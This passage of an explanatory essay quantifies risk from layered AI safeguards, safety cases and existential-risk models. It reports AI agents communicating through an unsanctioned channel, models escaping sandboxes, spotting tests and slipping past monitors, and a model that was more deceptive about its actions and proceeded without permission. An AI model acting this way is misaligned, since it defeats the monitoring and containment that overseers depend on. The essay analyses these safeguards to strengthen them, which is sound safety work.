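Developers can justify stacking safeguards without accepting the figure of one in ten billion. OpenAI claims only that if one layer fails, others can help to prevent harm, limit it or raise the alarm. To illustrate how much this partial protection may reduce risk, suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared condition, such as early deception, holds. If it does, each layer fails half the time, independently of the others. If it doesn't, each layer fails one time in 100.

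| Layers | All fail, if wrongly treated as independent | All fail, allowing for the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.3% |

Three layers reduce the risk almost fivefold, which is a worthwhile gain of more than two halvings. Multiplying the stand-alone failure rates, however, would give a reduction of almost 300-fold. Making the risk 1,000 times lower than with a single layer would take eleven layers instead of four.

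In this example, halving the chance of the shared condition would reduce the risk as much as adding a fourth layer. If each layer failed 90% of the time under that condition, a fourth would remove only about a tenth of the remaining risk, and making the condition less likely would be far more useful than adding the layer.

Real layers may share causes of failure that are harder to see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that OpenAI agents assumed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, which is evidence against treating their failures as independent.

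A capable agent looking for a way around its safeguards can test one after another. Greater capability may therefore be a common cause of failure across safeguards, as a flood is at a reactor. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The same abilities could also help a model recognise a test or find a hole in its sandbox, which would weaken monitoring, testing and containment together.

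That makes it sensible to combine very different kinds of layers. A model that has learned to deceive its trainers still can't reach the internet if it has no connection. OpenAI now thinks that developers should train their most capable models without live internet access. It gets teams of its strongest models to try to escape from their sandboxes, reach the internet or contact other agents. This tests the separation against the kind of system it has to contain, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the separation works if the models weren't trying their best.

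### From test scores to probabilities

To compare layered safeguards with a risk limit, somebody has to turn test results into a probability of harm. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that try to do this. Each model works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts break a type of attack into steps. They estimate how many groups attempt it without AI, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.
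2. Experts look at how well an AI system scores on standard hacking tests and estimate how a system with that score would change each number. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts.
3. A computer draws a value at random from the range given for each number, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make two attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 10%, the expected damage triples to $300 million.

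Such estimates are very uncertain. If each of the four numbers is uncertain by a factor of three, measured as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of nine. Around a central estimate of $300 million, the 90% range runs from about $8 million to $11 billion. For 95% confidence that the true value is below a limit, the central estimate would have to be about 37 times lower than the limit, so the uncertainty alone requires halving the central estimate about five times. The errors may well not be independent, because the same experts read the same test scores. If all four estimates were wrong in the same direction and to the same degree, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 81.

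In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Even with that level of AI capability, the median fell to 0.4% if companies' models had strong safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove 73% of the higher risk, or almost two halvings. DNA screening is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the AI model.

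Even 0.4% is very high by the standards of other industries. The British limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 100,000. The experts attributed 0.1% of the risk to AI (0.4% minus 0.3%), which is 10,000 times this scaled limit. That risk would have to be halved fourteen more times to fall below it.

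The comparison is rough because the British rule covers a single industrial site and the survey covers the whole world. The experts were also giving opinions about an event that has never happened. But even if they overestimated AI's contribution a hundredfold, the actual contribution would still be 100 times the scaled limit.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues tried to estimate how well such barriers will work. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games and fitted curves to the results. They measured the gap between the models with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player scores about ten points for each one the weaker player scores, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debates and 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden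 flaws in code. If those rates held outside the games, the debate barrier would about halve the risk, and the code barrier would reduce it much less. Both would become less effective as the gap widened.

Tegmark has called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build it. He is following the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. But the result has to be compared with an agreed limit, which AI companies don't have. The argument behind the calculation may also be wrong, as physicists learned from the collider debates.

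### Joining the layers in a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. Applying this definition requires somebody to have decided what is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", which also doesn't specify what is acceptable.

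Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed a general method for AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The developer lists the outcomes it can't accept, divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part and then considers how the parts might cause harm together. It can use four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
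- **Control:** the system might be able to, but outside safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

Early models were safe because they weren't capable of much. That argument is the first to fail as models improve. Developers then have to rely on control, and later on trustworthiness, which is harder to test.

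A hypothetical control argument shows how a safety case would combine the layers. Suppose a company wants to show that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of doing serious damage. Its tests suggest that the agent will attempt something dangerous at most ten times a year. The monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the sandbox fails to contain one in 100 of those the monitor misses. The expected number of successful attempts is therefore at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. That limit is ten times the target, so the company needs another barrier or better evidence about the existing ones.

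Testing these safeguards takes many staged attempts. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than one attempt in 100, testers need about 300 staged attempts without a miss. For the sandbox, they need 300 attempts that got past the monitor, because those are the cases in which the sandbox matters. If one attempt in 100 gets past the monitor, testers must stage about 30,000. Testing the sandbox with the monitor switched off is much quicker, but it doesn't show whether the tricks that get past the monitor also defeat the sandbox. All of these tests provide only weak evidence if the staged attempts differ from what a real agent would do.

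In 2024 Anthropic wrote that an AI safety case should ideally conclude with "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". OpenAI is less ambitious for now. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour can emerge with each advance in capability.

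The proposed documents cover three layers: training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. They don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

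The dissent resembles the "red team" that Ord and colleagues recommended for colliders. It should catch some errors, though a colleague at the same company may share the training team's assumptions and its interest in finishing the model. Press accounts of the guidelines describe vetoes and procedures but no probability that a safety case must reach, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to continue. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought fully carrying out the plan would be a huge improvement on current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough.

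### Why new models make old evidence less useful

A dike or a reactor may stay in service for decades, while leading AI companies replace their models within months. Evidence about the old model is then less useful for judging the new one, as with any software replacement.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company tried a model it had trained to work on long tasks, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. The old tests may have measured what they were meant to measure, but the new model could fail in ways that hadn't mattered before.

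A new model can also behave worse than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to proceed with a task without asking permission. Testing caught the problem before release, but a safety case that relied on each model behaving at least as well as the last would have been wrong.

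Frequent replacement also limits how low a risk a catastrophe-free record can establish. Suppose a company replaces its model every three months, and each model causes no catastrophe while in use. By the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, each record shows with 95% confidence only that the model would cause fewer than twelve catastrophes a year. Running more copies doesn't lower this annual bound. If the model carries out a million tasks a day, it completes about 90 million in three months, which supports a much lower risk *per task*, but the company will also run 365 million tasks a year, so the bound is still about twelve.

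Keeping each model for a year would lower the bound to three catastrophes a year, which is still far above a target of 1 in 10,000. Slower replacement would mainly give developers more time to find and understand faults before the next model arrives.

Some safety evidence stays valid longer than other evidence. A test of whether a model lies applies mostly to that model. Evidence that a computer cluster has no internet connection can last much longer, as long as nobody changes the network and the next model can't get past the isolation. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company should pause the affected training runs if a newly discovered security flaw undermines a safety case.

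Test methods have to change too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-question tests can miss how models behave as a conversation develops. But if developers change the test with every model, they can't tell whether a lower failure rate means a safer model or an easier test. Running some of the old tests alongside the new ones would help, and developers could also count precursors, such as blocked escape attempts, the same way for each model, as nuclear regulators do for reactors.

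## Humanity's long-run survival: how low the risk must go, and for how long

Most of the limits so far apply to a single year, flight or mission. Whether they are strict enough for humanity as a whole depends on how long people want humanity to last.

An *existential catastrophe*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is either humanity's early extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential for a good future. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of one by 2100 at one in six. He thinks humanity should aim for *existential security*, a state in which this risk is low and stays low.

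### Longer horizons need lower risks

The table shows the highest constant risk at which humanity has an even chance of surviving for a given time. The last column starts from a risk of 20% per century, a round figure that Thorstad uses for pessimistic estimates like Ord's.

| Time to survive | Highest risk per century for an even chance | Halvings from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 15 | 2 |
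| 10,000 years | 1 in 145 | 5 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,400 | 12 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 14 million | 22 |

Making the horizon ten times longer takes a little over three more halvings of the risk, and so does raising the chance of survival from 50% to about 90%.

A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would give humanity a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years even if people created no risk themselves. An even chance of lasting a billion years would require cutting the natural risk more than a thousand-fold, in addition to reducing the risk people create.

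### What each halving is worth

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of the future's value, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops further. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

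At 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk r and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv for any r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more to remove but makes humanity less likely to reach later centuries, and the two effects cancel.

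Permanently halving the risk r raises the future's value from v(1 − r)/r to v(2 − r)/r, a gain of v/r. Each permanent halving is therefore worth twice as much as the one before, though it prevents half as many deaths this century. The next table assumes a population of eight billion.

| Permanent halving | Risk per century, before and after | Expected deaths averted this century | Gain in the future's value, in centuries |
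|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% to 10% | 800 million | 5 |
| 2nd | 10% to 5% | 400 million | 10 |
| 5th | 1.25% to 0.63% | 50 million | 80 |
| 10th | 0.039% to 0.020% | 1.6 million | 2,560 |

In the simple model, the tenth permanent halving of extinction risk prevents 1/512 as many deaths this century as the first, but adds 512 times as much to humanity's expected future. Each halving adds twice as much as the one before, so if one is worth its cost, the next is too, unless it costs more than twice as much. This is one answer to the worry that the last steps of a long programme achieve too little to justify their cost. The worry does apply to Dutch flood risk, where each halving costs about the same but prevents half as much damage as the last, so further halvings eventually stop being worth their cost.

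However, the rising value of later halvings depends on covering every pathway and on giving people in the distant future almost the same weight as people today. Suppose a pathway that none of the measures affects adds another 1% risk per century. The first halving then gains 4.4 centuries, and the tenth gains only 1.8 instead of 2,560. Valuing each century 1% less than the one before has exactly the same effect.

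*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows how much the other risks can matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% might save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the cost per year of life rises to $50 even if the cut is permanent, and to $250 if it lasts only a century.

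### How long a reduction lasts

In the simple model, halving the risk for N centuries, after which it returns to r, gains:

(v/r) × [1 − (1 − r/2)^N]

| How long the halving lasts | Gain from the 1st halving, in centuries | Gain from the 10th halving, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 centuries | 3.3 | 5 |
| 100 centuries | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000 centuries | 5 | 454 |
| For ever | 5 | 2,560 |

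Even if the first nine halvings are permanent, as the right-hand column assumes, the tenth is worth hardly more than the first unless it lasts thousands of years. Thorstad accepts that new international institutions might reduce the risk for several centuries, but he doubts that they or their successors would still be doing so in millions of years. Removing the risk completely for N centuries would add only N centuries' worth of value to the future.

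A small chance of losing all the risk reductions is just as damaging, so existential security requires the risk to stay low. Suppose ten halvings have lowered the risk to about 0.02% per century, but each century brings a 1% chance that it returns to 20% for good. The future is then worth 102 centuries instead of 5,119. To keep half of the 5,119 centuries, the chance of a relapse would have to be about as low as the remaining risk, 1 in 5,000 per century.

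Knowledge may last longer than institutions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a period of rapid progress in AI in which safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and a large enough addition halves the risk at every later moment. The reference scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving the risk from the start would raise the chance of survival from 25% to its square root, 50%. Because three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of AI's development, even halving the risk from the midpoint onward would raise survival to 42%. But knowledge keeps reducing risk only if people keep using it and the dangers don't change too much.

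### A small change that takes seventeen halvings

Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving 100 million lives. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which comes to 10^16 lives of a century each, and multiplied by 1 in 100 million. (Kent also counted future lives when he tightened his limit for colliders.)

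Thorstad objects that Bostrom's "small" reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. To reduce that by 1 in 100 million, humanity must end up with at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving ten million centuries. If the risk is constant:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 1/100,000,000, so r = 18.4/10,000,000

That is about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad gives about 1.6 in a million, which would make the chance of survival roughly 1 in 9 million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. Getting from 20% to either figure would take a reduction of more than 100,000-fold, or about seventeen halvings, and the risk would have to stay that low for a billion years.

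Billion-year survival is also a poor measure of progress, because almost all the visible improvement comes from the last few halvings of risk, although the early ones are just as necessary. Each permanent halving raises the chance of survival to its square root. From a risk of 1.8 in a million, the next five halvings raise the chance of survival from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, 1 in 10, about 1 in 3, and finally 56%.

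### Is the danger temporary?

Readers of Thorstad's post replied that the risk need not be constant. One of them imagined that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the following billion. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% would be enough to raise the chance of long-term survival by 1 in 100 million. As with nuclear war, humanity can survive indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

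The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates what a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20% per century during that period and much lower afterwards:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
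| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk were constant, the same reduction would be worth a tenth of a century. It can be worth 1,600 times as much if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Even a reduction that lasts a single century can therefore be very valuable, provided that something else makes the following centuries safe. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so the safe future adds very little to the reduction's value.

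Thorstad doubts that anything will reduce the risk enough. People think the present risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how this would lower the risk sufficiently. Greater international unity might lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens', but this would make the problem less than seven times as important to India and China, which each already have more than 15% of the world's population.

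Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, which account for little of the total risk in Ord's estimate. Thorstad argues that a colony on Mars would offer much less protection against an engineered disease that people could carry there, or a hostile machine that had taken over the Earth. The distances between stars might eventually help protect more remote settlements, but not for many millennia.

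These are good objections to being confident that the danger will pass, but they don't show that it won't. Even a modest chance that the dangerous period is short can account for most of the expected value. A 10% chance of the 160-century case in the table contributes 16 centuries by itself. Thorstad replies that assigning a probability to a model is no substitute for an argument that the model is right.

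### Will richer societies buy more safety?

Thorstad considers economic growth among the best arguments for a temporary danger. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this into a model:

annual risk = constant × A^α × x^β

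A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Society gives up the rest by spending on safety or banning dangerous products. At first, people are too poor to give up any consumption, and the risk rises with technology. Later, they lower x quickly enough for the risk to fall.

In their illustration, the risk of a man-made catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years, and in the long run halves about every 170 years. Under these assumptions, the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens is 65%. If the risk were instead 1% a year today and fell at that long-run rate from now on, the chance would be about 8%.

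Long-run survival requires two conditions. First, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer; otherwise the risk levels off or falls too slowly, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Second, it must be possible to make an advanced society safer without reducing its consumption below today's level, which in the formula means β is greater than α.

If dangerous technology already exists, stopping all progress would leave humanity exposed to it indefinitely. In the model, jumping forward ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten risky years. In a revised version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But if the danger comes from *developing* new technology, faster growth may raise or lower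 the risk.

There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research into alternative energy. Health spending is weak evidence because patients benefit from their own treatment, while a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects everyone else. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others.

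Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal, though they cite work arguing that actual policy is far from it. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, for treating consumption rather than technology as the source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model avoids that problem, but it doesn't remove his doubts about governments. In an online discussion of the draft, a critic added that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This objection is serious for nuclear rivals, which may use new wealth to compete instead of making each other safer.

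### Prevention, response and survival

Growth alone won't lower the risk, so people also have to decide where to spend money on reducing it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where the factors are the probabilities that a disaster starts (c), then spreads across the world (g), and then kills the survivors (e).

Suppose, with invented costs, that the first halving of each of the three factors costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion, the third $4 billion and so on. With $21 billion, a government could halve a single factor four times, cutting the risk 16-fold. If it split the same money equally among all three, it could buy nine halvings, a 512-fold cut. If one factor can't be reduced, as with the global spread of damage from a large asteroid, the money would buy six halvings of the other two. With only $1 billion, the government couldn't spread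 its spending and should pick the cheapest halving.

Where money is best spent also depends on how many threats a measure affects. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify threats by how they get past each stage. A nuclear war set off by a false alarm and an asteroid strike start differently, but both could fill the air with dust or soot and stop crops from growing. A better early-warning system for missiles would reduce only the first danger, while securing food supplies would help against both, and against causes of crop failure that nobody has foreseen.

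Counting only extinction can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose c, g and e are each 10%, so that the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Halving either c or e would halve that chance, but only halving c would also prevent disasters that kill millions and leave survivors, so prevention is the better choice if the costs are similar.

Some conditions weaken all three stages at once. A regional war may never threaten extinction, but it can stop governments from cooperating to prevent a pandemic, contain it or help survivors rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion forced aircraft to use the same route for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, humanity could survive one catastrophe but be left unable to withstand a second.
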